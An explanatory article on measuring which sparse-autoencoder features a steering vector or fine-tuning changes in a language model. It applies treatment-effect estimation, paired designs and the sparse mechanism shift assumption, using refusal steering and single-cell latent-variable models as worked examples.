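# Estimating which features of a language model an intervention changes

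## Features, interventions and treatment effects

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To change how a trained model behaves, people can train it further, which changes its weights, or leave the weights alone and add a vector to its internal computation while it runs. Both are interventions in the sense used in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. A feature is a property that the model represents internally. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, want to know which features an intervention has changed.

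In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built vectors meant to make a model refuse requests and added them at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter chat model from Google. They tested the model on 100 prompts that should be refused and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. With a vector derived from safety prompts, the model refused all 200. Suppose someone measures 16,384 features with and without this vector and finds that a thousand of the measurements differ. A few of those features may represent refusal itself. Others may have changed because a model that is refusing also tends to apologise or mention the law, and some measurements may differ only because the measuring instrument is imprecise. The task is to estimate which features the vector acted on.

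Two ideas from causal research can help estimate which features an intervention changes. The average treatment effect, standard in medical trials, measures how far the intervention moves each feature's reading on average. The sparse mechanism shift assumption helps identify where the change began among the readings that moved. It comes from causal representation learning, whose methods researchers have tried mostly on single-cell biology and images. Neither idea automatically applies to language models, because their features depend on one another and the intervention usually isn't assigned at random.

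### Activations and directions

A model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each through a stack of layers. The vector of numbers that it computes for one token at one layer is an activation, usually some hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic, which is mostly addition:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP)

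Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each token separately. Every layer adds to the activation it receives, so anything written into the activation at layer 5 can still be there at layer 20. The same is true of a vector that an experimenter adds.

Single numbers within an activation are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers usually assume instead that a concept corresponds to a direction. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of directions, and its dot product with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Many researchers also suspect that models have far more of these directions than the activation has dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, and they overlap slightly.

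Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false because two language models, GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week on a circle. Plenty of evidence from language models supports the weak version, including results for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places. The evidence for a direction can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout could tell black discs from white only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but it told the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only relative to a model,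 a place in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A list of the features that an intervention changes is therefore also well defined only relative to these four things.

### Sparse autoencoders

To get the directions, researchers train a second, much smaller network on a large sample of activations. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary:

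z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions, and each coordinate of z is the reading of one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many or large readings.

In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The rows of W_e are the same three vectors, and the biases are zero. The activation h = (2, 0) has dot products 2, −1 and −1 with the directions, so ReLU gives z = (2, 0, 0), and 2d₁ rebuilds h exactly. Because the three directions sum to zero, z = (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild h exactly. But with λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for that solution and 0.2 for the first, so training favours the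 first.

Barez and colleagues note that training usually holds the dictionary's directions at length one, since the network could otherwise lower its penalty by shrinking every reading and lengthening every direction. They also note that the penalty shrinks readings anyway, so a feature can read low when it is plainly present. Newer variants avoid this by giving each feature a threshold below which it reads zero, or by keeping only the largest few readings. With any of these methods, a change of 1.5 in a reading is in the units of one particular dictionary, and a small push may not register at all. People or other models name the features after training by looking at the texts on which each reads highest.

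### Steering vectors and fine-tuning

A steering vector usually comes from contrasting prompts. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each set at a given layer and token position, and subtracted:

v = mean h (harmful) − mean h (harmless)

They then replaced h with h + αv at every token of the prompt and the reply. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing, and a negative α pushes it towards complying. For the same text, steering changes nothing below the steering layer but can change everything above it.

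Harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic and wording as well as in whether a model refuses them, and the subtraction captures all of these differences. A stricter method uses matched pairs. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) took 340 questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They paired each question with one answer that shows the trait and one that does not, randomised which answer was labelled A, and averaged the 340 differences. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes another method, which adds a single dictionary direction without using a contrast.

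It would be convenient to feed v itself to the autoencoder and read off its contents. Mayne and colleagues showed that this misleads, because the autoencoder learned to decompose activations and a difference between activations is a different sort of object. The safer course is to read the model's activations with the vector and without it. Even then the readings need care, as the toy dictionary makes plain. Start from h = (2, 0) and push along d₂ only:

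| Vector added | New activation | Dot products | Readings z |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1 × d₂ | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 × d₂ | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |

The weaker push acts along the second direction and changes only the first reading, while the stronger push changes both. Real dictionaries are far less crowded than three directions in a plane, but their directions still overlap, so a coordinate also responds to properties that mainly belong to another. This fault is called leakage.

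Fine-tuning, the other intervention, trains the model further on chosen examples. It adjusts the weights, so the attention and MLP functions themselves change, possibly in every layer. The change doesn't enter at one place, and no single α controls its size. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes steering as requiring fewer resources, since fine-tuning needs a curated dataset. For measurement, the bigger difference is that a steering vector is known exactly and leaves the rest of the computation as it was.

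### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

Let Y be something one measures, say the reading of a refusal feature on a given prompt. Let T be 1 if the vector is present and 0 if it is absent. Each prompt then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), and the average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference between them:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

In medicine, we never see a patient's outcome both with and without a drug, because the patient either took it or did not. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who did not gives the wrong effect if the two groups already differed. Suppose that the refusal feature is 4 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, and that the steering vector adds 2 to it on every prompt. Someone who steers only the harmful prompts and compares them with unsteered harmless ones gets 6 − 1 = 5. The vector's effect is 2, and the other 3 is the difference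 between the two kinds of prompt before steering.

Now toss a coin for each prompt. On average the steered group has a mean of (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 and the unsteered group a mean of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and the difference is 2, as it should be. In symbols:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The first step assumes consistency, meaning that the observed outcome is Y(1) for a treated unit and Y(0) for an untreated one. The second step requires treatment to be independent of the potential outcomes, which the coin flip ensures. Treating one unit must also not affect another unit's outcome. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) sets out this reasoning and applies it to SAE readings, though on images and on videos of ants rather than on a language model. With a language model, an experimenter can often improve on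 the coin flip by running the same prompt with and without the intervention.

Replacing Y in the ATE with the reading z_j of feature j gives a feature effect, τ_j = E[z_j(1) − z_j(0)]. Chalnev and colleagues measured such effects on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of the model in the refusal case. They had the model write 896 short continuations with and without a steering vector, ran the texts back through the model, and calculated the difference in mean reading for each of the 16,384 features in a layer-12 dictionary. One result, which they say they cherry-picked, concerns a feature that fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years. The largest effect, 4.58, was on a feature with no clear meaning that is active on 45 per cent of tokens. The second largest, 1.38, was on a feature for "the number two",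 followed by several features for digits and years. The month feature is not in the top ten, so looking only at the largest effects would have missed the feature whose direction the experimenters added.

An average effect can also hide differences between contexts. If a feature rises on half the prompts and falls by the same amount on the rest, its average effect is zero. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added single dictionary directions to four language models and compared the change in output scores in each context with the average change. In the small model Pythia-70M, the two aligned well, with mean absolute cosines of at least 0.80 in the groups of features tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean absolute cosine was about 0.2. Duan measured outputs rather than feature readings, but the result is a reason to check how much a feature's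 effect varies across contexts before relying on its mean.

### Sparse mechanism shifts

Most research on causality takes the variables as given. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) pointed out that raw data such as pixels don't come divided into such variables, and they made finding the variables a research problem of its own. Causal representation learning tries to recover the latent (unobserved) variables that generated low-level observations. These variables are the counterpart of a language model's features.

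In this framework each variable gets its value from its direct causes, its parents, plus independent noise: X_i = f_i(parents of X_i, U_i). The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable,

P(X₁, …, X_n) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(X_n | parents of X_n),

and each factor is a mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the point of writing it this way with weather stations. Altitude influences temperature. Between Austria and Switzerland the distribution of altitudes differs, but the temperature to expect at a given altitude stays about the same, so one factor changes and the other does not. Factor the same data backwards, into temperature and then altitude given temperature, and both factors change.

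From this they drew the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution tend to be local in the causal factorisation: "they should usually not affect all factors simultaneously". They trace it to Herbert Simon's idea that causal structure stays the same as background conditions vary. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) restate the hypothesis as shifts that stem from changes in a small number of conditional distributions, and use it to work out which variable causes which.

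A chain of three variables shows what the assumption adds to the ATE. Let X₁ = U₁, X₂ = 2X₁ + U₂ and X₃ = −X₂ + U₃, and let an intervention add 1 to X₁. The treatment effects are 1, 2 and −2, so all three variables change, and X₁ changes least even though the intervention acted on it. A target is a variable whose own mechanism the intervention changes, such as X₁. A downstream change is a change in a variable that is not a target but depends on one, such as X₂ or X₃. The treatment effects alone cannot distinguish targets from downstream changes, because an intervention that added 1, 2 and −2 to three unconnected variables would produce the same effects. To distinguish them, we use the dependence between the variables and prefer the explanation in which fewer mechanisms changed.

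In *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022) present a model of gene activity in which each genetic or chemical perturbation acts on a small, unknown subset of latent variables. Fitting the model estimates which ones. Identifiability, meaning whether enough data would determine the true latent variables, is a separate question.

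Taken literally, the assumption is implausible for a steering vector. At the steering layer, adding αv shifts the input to feature j's ReLU by α times the dot product of v with that feature's row of W_e, and in a space of thousands of dimensions that product is almost never exactly zero. Nearly every feature is therefore a target to some small degree. A push that makes a model refuse every request is also not a small change in any ordinary sense. A looser version of the assumption, in which a few features receive most of the push, has some support. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the average of the dictionary directions of ten refusal-related features. For the safety prompts, the model again refused all 200 test prompts, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. Ten features were enough to reproduce the behaviour, but this result doesn't show how many features the original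 vector acted on.

All the feature readings at one layer come from the same activation, so none of them causes another there. Features depend on one another through later layers and, once the model starts writing, through the words it has already produced. Duan observed the first route directly when a push along one direction at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B also moved features in a separate dictionary at layer 20. Cheng and colleagues traced how refusal steering spreads through three language models and found that roughly a tenth of the connections above the steering layer carried 85 per cent of its effect on the output. The route by which the change travels is therefore sparse, but this can be true whether the steering vector had five targets or five thousand. Fine-tuning is harder to fit into the scheme because it can rewrite the functions in every layer at once, and nothing in the procedure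 itself keeps the number of changed mechanisms small.

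## Stating the effect when nothing was randomised

To separate targets from downstream changes, one first needs the changes themselves, measured with known error. "The effect of the vector on the refusal feature" is too vague to measure. With every choice written in, the feature effect is

τ_j = E[z_j(x; a) − z_j(x; b)], with x drawn from P,

where a and b are the two conditions under comparison, P is the collection of prompts to average over, and the reading z_j comes from a chosen layer and chosen token positions. The text that follows the prompt may be the same in both conditions, or it may be whatever each model writes. Two teams that settle these choices differently can report different effects for the same vector and feature, and both can be right.

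### The choices inside the definition

Condition b is usually the unaltered model, but a random edit of the same size is often more informative, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) makes this comparison for edits to single SAE features while a model answers multiple-choice questions. At one token position, the researchers' selected features moved the margin between answers by 0.154 on average, and random features moved it by 0.237. The selected features therefore had an effect there compared with no edit, but not a larger one than random features. At other positions, they moved the margin more than random features did.

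The strength α is part of condition a. Chalnev and colleagues set it separately for each vector so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5, which compares vectors at equal disruption rather than equal length. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) instead compares a push of +ε with a push of −ε and divides the difference by 2ε. This works well for an output that responds smoothly, but it can mislead for a feature reading that sits exactly at its threshold. A push of +0.5 may raise such a reading from 0 to 0.5, while a push of −0.5 leaves it at 0. The formula then gives an effect of 0.5 per unit of push, whereas comparing the +0.5 push with the unaltered model gives 1.

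The choice of prompts matters just as much. Duan measured each effect on a mixture of passages, including some where the feature fires most strongly and some where it barely fires. This is a sensible way to see how a feature behaves across its range, but the average effect over such a mixture isn't the average over ordinary text. Pooling different kinds of prompts causes problems even for purely observational scores, which can also differ from the effects of intervening. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a classifier fitted to all of a task's prompts at once mostly detected differences in the answers and in prompt length.

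If the text is the same in both conditions, the change in every feature reading at the steering layer follows from αv and the encoder's weights, so the experimenter learns nothing about how the model responds. Duan therefore read the features at a later layer, two above the steering layer in GPT-2-small and four above it in Gemma-2-2B. Duan counted changes only in a fixed panel of frequently active features, so a rare feature that steering switched on would not be counted. Averaging over token positions can also hide an effect. If a feature rises by 2 on the last token of a 40-token prompt and nowhere else, its average change over the prompt is 0.05.

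### Running the same prompt twice

Running a language model doesn't change its weights, so an experimenter can run each prompt with and without the vector and see both potential outcomes. On fixed text, repeated runs give the same readings, apart from rounding differences on some hardware, and prompts run separately don't affect one another.

Suppose the readings of one feature on four prompts are as follows:

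| Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The mean change is 0.5 whether or not one keeps track of which reading belongs to which prompt. The standard error, which estimates how much that mean would vary from one sample of prompts to another, depends on it heavily:

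paired: √(0.0067 / 4) = 0.04

unpaired: √(0.917 / 4 + 0.990 / 4) = 0.69

The paired formula uses the variance of the four changes. The unpaired one adds the variances of the two columns, so it counts differences between prompts as noise, although they have nothing to do with the vector. According to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pairing lowers the variance of the estimate by twice the covariance of the two columns, divided by n. Here the columns are almost perfectly correlated, so an unpaired study would need about 1,140 prompts in each condition to match the precision of these four pairs. Gains on real data are smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which concerns benchmark scores rather than feature readings, reports that pairing and averaging over repeated answers can together reveal differences several times smaller.

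If these four prompts were the only ones of interest, the effect would be exactly 0.5, with no standard error. The uncertainty comes from treating them as a sample from P.

### Why a prompt counts only once

A study with four prompts of ten tokens each has forty readings per condition, but these are not forty independent samples. Suppose each change in the table is the same at all ten tokens of its prompt. The extra tokens then add no information, yet the usual formula applied to forty changes gives a standard error of 0.011, which is nearly four times too small.

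Real tokens also repeat each other, though less exactly. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how long the signal along a feature's direction stays raised after the feature fires in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences stitched together from sentences of different documents. Some of the dependence therefore comes from the document as a whole, such as its topic, and not just from neighbouring words. An ordinary dictionary doesn't correct for this, because SAE training implicitly treats features as independent from one token to the next, as *Priors in Time* (2025) shows. A second problem is that attention carries a push at one token to later tokens, so treating one token changes the outcome of another, which the definition of the ATE rules out.

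The simplest solution is to average the changes within each prompt. This also gives every prompt equal weight, whereas pooling tokens gives more weight to long prompts. When the tokens have to stay separate, clustered standard errors can account for the correlation within each group of tokens. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on benchmarks, and for DROP, where many questions share one passage, the clustered error was three times as large. The group can be wider than a prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

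### Fixed text and free text

Everything so far assumes that both conditions process the same words. If each model writes its own reply, the vector affects a feature's reading in two ways. It changes the activations directly, and it also changes the text that produces them. The measured difference combines both effects.

| | Reply written without the vector | Reply written with the vector |
|---|---|---|
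| Reading taken without the vector | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Reading taken with the vector | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The total effect is 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5. Applying the vector first, to the original reply, adds 0.7, and then changing the text adds 0.8. Changing the text first adds 1.2, and then applying the vector adds 0.3. Neither split is the correct one, so a report should state which text was held fixed. Chalnev and colleagues used free text and did not pair the outputs, so their feature effects mainly reflect what the model came to write about. That suits their aim of predicting behaviour. Fixed text is better for finding out what a vector acts on inside the model, though its weakness is that a model strongly pushed to refuse may have to process a helpful reply it would never have written.

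Free text is also noisy, since a model samples its words at random. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest word, removes the randomness but changes what is being measured. In an example from Miller, it raises the lowest attainable variance from 1/12 to 1/4, because every graded answer then gets full credit or none. Miller recommends averaging several replies per prompt instead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes another useful check, comparing two samples from the same unaltered model, where any apparent effect is noise.

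Estimating the effect of a concept in the text is harder than estimating the effect of the vector. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, want to know how a property of a text, such as insults, affects its readers. They had three chat models respond to council-meeting speeches, political advertisements and Reddit comments while they added one dictionary direction at 25 strengths, which gave 607,500 texts. In one case, the speaker wants to ban leaf blowers, and Qwen2.5-7B agrees when no direction is added. Adding a direction labelled "insults" at moderate strength produces a polite reply that opposes the ban, and adding it at a higher strength produces an attack on the speaker. If readers dislike the last reply, the reason may be the insult or the disagreement.

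Feldman and colleagues count a text as treated (T = 1) if its activations are in the top fifth for alignment with the feature's direction, and as untreated if they are in the bottom fifth. Comparing the two groups' mean outcomes gives a biased estimate whenever the texts also differ in other ways. The standard remedy is to control for those differences, for instance with an embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text. But the embedding also encodes the insults, and in their data it predicted T almost perfectly, leaving hardly any treated and untreated texts with similar embeddings to compare. Researchers in causal inference call this a failure of positivity.

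Their remedy is residualisation. They predict each coordinate of the embedding from T, subtract the prediction and control for the remainder. A cruder version drops the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings vary most. They state that the bias is then at most 2Lδ, though their proof gives Lδ. Here δ is how much the other properties still differ between treated and untreated texts with the same controls, and L is how sensitive the outcome is to those properties. In simulations with a true effect of 5, controlling for the full embedding produced an average error of about 4, and residualising cut it to between 1.0 and 1.6, depending on the model and the version.

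This is weaker support than it seems. Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so the controls contained everything that mattered by construction, which might not be true of real text. Because T has only two values, predicting a coordinate from T gives each group's average, and subtracting it makes the groups' averages equal. If the insult direction also shifts the model's stance, this subtraction removes the average shift in stance from the controls but leaves it in the estimated effect of insults. That shift is part of δ, which nobody has measured. The method also failed for some features that steered poorly. In Qwen, the coordinate-by-coordinate version had an average error of 379 on these features. Anyone who measures feature readings can avoid these problems more easily than someone who studies human readers, by giving both models the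 same text.

### What remains unrandomised

A paired comparison on fixed text shows that the vector changed the reading on the tested prompts. The further conclusions people usually want to draw depend on things that nobody randomised.

The data used to build a vector limits what its effects can be attributed to. Feature effects measured with the vector of Cheng and colleagues would be correct as effects of that vector, but not as effects of harmfulness, because the instructions used to build it also differed in other ways. Matched pairs like those of Mayne and colleagues remove some of these differences but can leave others, such as tone. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of honesty and formality. If the honest answers in a contrast set are also the formal ones, that set cannot be used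 to determine which of the two a direction represents. A second set in which the honest answers are informal would help. If the first vector is honesty plus formality and the second is honesty minus formality, their average is honesty alone, assuming that the concepts add in this way.

Fine-tuning data also combines several properties, and they are harder to list in full. A set of example refusals may also be short, polite and in one company's house style. Running the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text shows how this update changed each feature. This comparison can't show whether the refusals or the politeness raised a given feature. That would require another model trained on examples that are just as short and polite but comply with the request.

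Even with such a comparison, each dataset usually has only one training run. A different random seed or order of examples would have produced different weights. The measured effect is for this particular fine-tuned model, and a claim about how the data affects models in general rests on a sample of one. Using more prompts shrinks the standard error, but only repeated training runs can reduce the uncertainty about how much the effect varies between runs.

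An average effect measured on one set of prompts may not hold where the model is used. Suppose a vector raises a refusal feature by 3 on harmful requests and by 0.2 on harmless ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, like the one Joad and colleagues used, the average effect is 1.6. In a service where 1 per cent of requests are harmful, it is 0.23. Reporting the two effects separately lets others reweight them for their own mix of requests, but this works only if harmful requests in the service resemble those in the test.

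### What a causal claim should state

Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating and to match it to their evidence. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causation. For refusal, the lowest rung concerns whether certain activations go together with refusing, the middle one whether changing them changes the rate of refusal, and the top one whether changing them would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Steering experiments provide evidence on the middle rung. They show that a vector can be used to change behaviour, but Joshi and colleagues object when people go on to say that the model "has a refusal variable", because the vector may mix several concepts or work by a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

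The vector that Joad and colleagues used to make Gemma refuse even harmless prompts is a good test of this objection. It may have made every request look dangerous, or it may have triggered stock refusal phrases regardless of the request. The refusal rate is the same in both cases. Feature effects could help distinguish them, since a feature for danger should rise in the first case and need not rise in the second, but only if that feature really represents danger. So the objection holds, because interpreting the vector this way depends on having interpreted the dictionary's features correctly.

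The argument about the top rung is less convincing for this kind of experiment. Joshi and colleagues say that a claim about one particular run requires a structural model, which is used to infer the hidden factors behind the run and hold them fixed. In medicine those factors are unknown, but on fixed text a language model's output depends only on the input and the weights. The experimenter has both, so rerunning the model with the intervention gives the counterfactual directly. If the model samples its words, the experimenter also needs to save the random numbers and reuse them. The experimenter still lacks a model of how concepts such as danger and refusal affect one another. The warning therefore applies to "the model would have complied had it not seen danger", and much less to "this reading would have been 0.5 lower without the vector".

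They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half used wording stronger than the method supported. This figure is rough because a language model made the main set of judgements, and seven models that repeated the exercise agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. People directed a check of 43 claims against the original papers.

Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar complaint in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* and propose a rule for authors. A paper should state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. It should then list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if they failed. The case for this rule depends more on its logic than on their survey of papers. None of the ten papers they read had a section devoted to such assumptions,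 though six discussed them in part. They report the same result for another 30 papers, but the coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section.

Some claims about steering need far more assumptions than others. "Adding this vector raised coordinate 812 by 0.5 at layer 24, on average over these 200 prompts with fixed text" needs almost none, because the experimenter saw the outcomes both with and without the vector. "The vector strengthened the model's representation of refusal" needs several that Lin and Liu list for sparse autoencoders, among them that the dictionary has found the directions the model uses and that each feature stands for one concept. "The vector acted on refusal, and the apologies followed from that" also needs the assumption that the vector changed few mechanisms. A larger steering effect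 supports none of these assumptions. Repeating the measurement with a second dictionary trained on the same activations would directly test whether the first dictionary found the directions the model uses. If nothing in the second dictionary corresponds to coordinate 812, the figure of 0.5 still stands, but there is much less reason to call it a change in refusal.

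## Models that infer an intervention's targets with a sparse prior

A statistical model can encode the assumption that an intervention changes few mechanisms in its prior, the probability distribution that describes what to expect before seeing the data. Fitting the model yields a set of latent variables and, for each intervention, a mask showing which variables it targets. Their developers tested these models on simulated data and on single cells, not on language models.

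In a typical cell experiment, biologists switch one or two chosen genes off or on in each of many thousands of cells, wait hours or days, and count the RNA copies of each gene. The counts for one cell correspond to an activation, and the latent variables represent biological processes. Biologists can't measure the same cell both with and without the change, so they can't make paired comparisons.

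### Learning latent variables and targets together

The models are variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder network, which takes an observation x and returns a probability distribution over the latent variables z, and a decoder network, which takes a draw from that distribution and predicts x. A sparse autoencoder has a similar shape, but a VAE also has a prior p(z), and training maximises

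E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how accurately the data can be reconstructed from the encoder's distribution, q(z | x). The second, the KL divergence, is a penalty that grows with the distance between that distribution and the prior. For two normal distributions with variance 1, it is half the squared difference between their means, so the penalty is 2 if the encoder's mean for a cell is 2 and the prior's mean is 0. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data under the model.

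Interventions enter through the prior. An earlier model, the iVAE, gives each intervention a its own vector of prior means μᵃ, so every latent variable may shift under every intervention. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, introduced what later papers call the sVAE, which multiplies those means by a mask. In its simplest form,

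z_i | a ~ Normal(γ_iᵃ μ_iᵃ, 1),

where γ_iᵃ is 1 if intervention a targets latent variable i and 0 if it does not. Training also subtracts a penalty proportional to the number of ones. Gradient methods can't adjust a number that has to be exactly 0 or 1, so the sVAE learns a probability for each mask entry, draws approximate zeros and ones from it, and adjusts the probability.

The penalty affects which latent variables the model learns, as well as the mask. Suppose one intervention shifts the first of two latent variables by 2 and another shifts the second by 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these shifts to (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). The decoder can undo the rotation, and rotation doesn't change a standard normal distribution, so both versions fit the data equally well. But the original needs two ones in its mask and the rotated version needs four, so the penalty favours the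 original. Identifiability theory addresses whether this is enough to single out the true variables.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with 10 latent variables and 20 observed ones, using two scores. R² measures how well a linear regression on the learned variables predicts the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient pairs each true variable with one learned variable and averages the correlations. Most of the competing methods scored high on R² but low on the correlation, because their learned variables contained the right information but mixed the true variables together. The sVAE performed about as well as the competing methods without its penalty, and clearly better with a suitable one. Too weak a penalty left too many ones in the mask, and too strong a penalty left too few.

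Their full model is for sequences. Its latent variables can depend on earlier latent variables as well as on the intervention, and a second mask records those dependencies. In their example, a remote control moves a robot, which may later kick a ball. The model can represent the ball's movement, a downstream change, separately from the control's effect on the robot. The single-cell versions omit the dependence on earlier latent variables.

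### The prior in sVAE+

Lopez and colleagues adapted the sVAE to cells and replaced the hand-tuned penalty with a prior on the mask. In their model, sVAE+, each of K interventions targets each latent variable with its own unknown probability:

π_iᵃ ~ Beta(1, K)

γ_iᵃ ~ Bernoulli(π_iᵃ)

z_i | a ~ Normal(μ_iᵃ, 1) if γ_iᵃ = 1, and Normal(0, 1) if γ_iᵃ = 0

A Beta(1, K) distribution has mean 1/(K + 1). With K = 100 interventions and 15 latent variables, the expected number of targets per intervention is about 0.15. With a single intervention, the prior becomes Beta(1, 1), which is flat between 0 and 1, and the expected share of variables that are targets is one half. Someone with one steering vector would get no sparsity from this prior unless they replaced K with a larger number.

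The decoder turns z into each gene's expected share of the cell's RNA. Multiplying that share by the total RNA captured from the cell gives the expected count, and the observed count follows a negative binomial distribution with that mean. This helps separate differences in how much RNA the equipment captured from biological differences. During training, the encoder estimates z for each cell, while the mask probabilities are free parameters shared by all cells that received the same intervention. After training, a latent variable counts as a target if its mask probability π_iᵃ is above 0.5.

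The threshold doesn't measure confidence. Lopez and colleagues found that the density of the mask varied with the number of cells, the number of interventions and the length of training. To address this, they set each π to the current mean of its mask entry rather than fitting it separately, and they acknowledge that this procedure gives no measure of uncertainty about the mask.

A rough calculation from their written objective shows what the threshold depends on instead. Suppose that n cells received the intervention and that the encoder places their average at m on some latent variable. Turning the mask entry on saves a penalty of m²/2 per cell, while the prior charges −(K − 1) log(1 − π). If the encoder stays fixed, the best balance is

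π = 1 − 2(K − 1)/(n m²),

which is above 0.5 when m is larger than √(4(K − 1)/n) in either direction. With 100 interventions and 500 cells each, that means a shift of 0.89 standard deviations. With 2,000 cells each, a shift of 0.45 is enough. A latent variable that shifts by 0.6 is therefore not a target in the smaller study and is one in the larger study, although the intervention is the same.

### How well sVAE+ finds known targets

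Lopez and colleagues simulated 100 interventions, each acting on one to three randomly chosen latent variables out of 15. They trained on 80 interventions and held out the other 20, with 500 cells per intervention (an appendix gives a total of 100,000 cells, which would be 1,000 per intervention). Because they had generated the data, they could compare the estimated latent variables and mask with the true ones.

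| Model | Mean correlation with true latent variables | Precision of targets | Recall of targets | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.46 | none estimated | none estimated | none estimated |
| iVAE | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| sVAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| sVAE+ | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Precision is the share of predicted targets that are real, recall is the share of real targets that are predicted, and F1 combines the two. The 80 training interventions have about 160 real targets in total. At these rates, sVAE+ would correctly predict about 75 of them and add about 64 false ones. The iVAE has no mask, so Lopez and colleagues took the two latent variables with the largest shifts under each intervention as the predicted targets. Picking two at random would give a precision of 0.13, so ranking the iVAE's mixed variables by shift size was barely better than guessing.

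sVAE+ recovers the variables well but the targets poorly, probably in part because of the same fault as leakage in a dictionary. Suppose that a learned variable is 0.88 times its true counterpart plus 0.47 times another true variable. It still correlates at 0.88 with its counterpart. But if an intervention shifts only the other variable, by 5 standard deviations, the learned variable moves by 2.4 and the mask marks it as a target. Lopez and colleagues used shifts of about that size in several of their simulations. Leakage explains false targets better than missed ones, so the low recall may have other causes.

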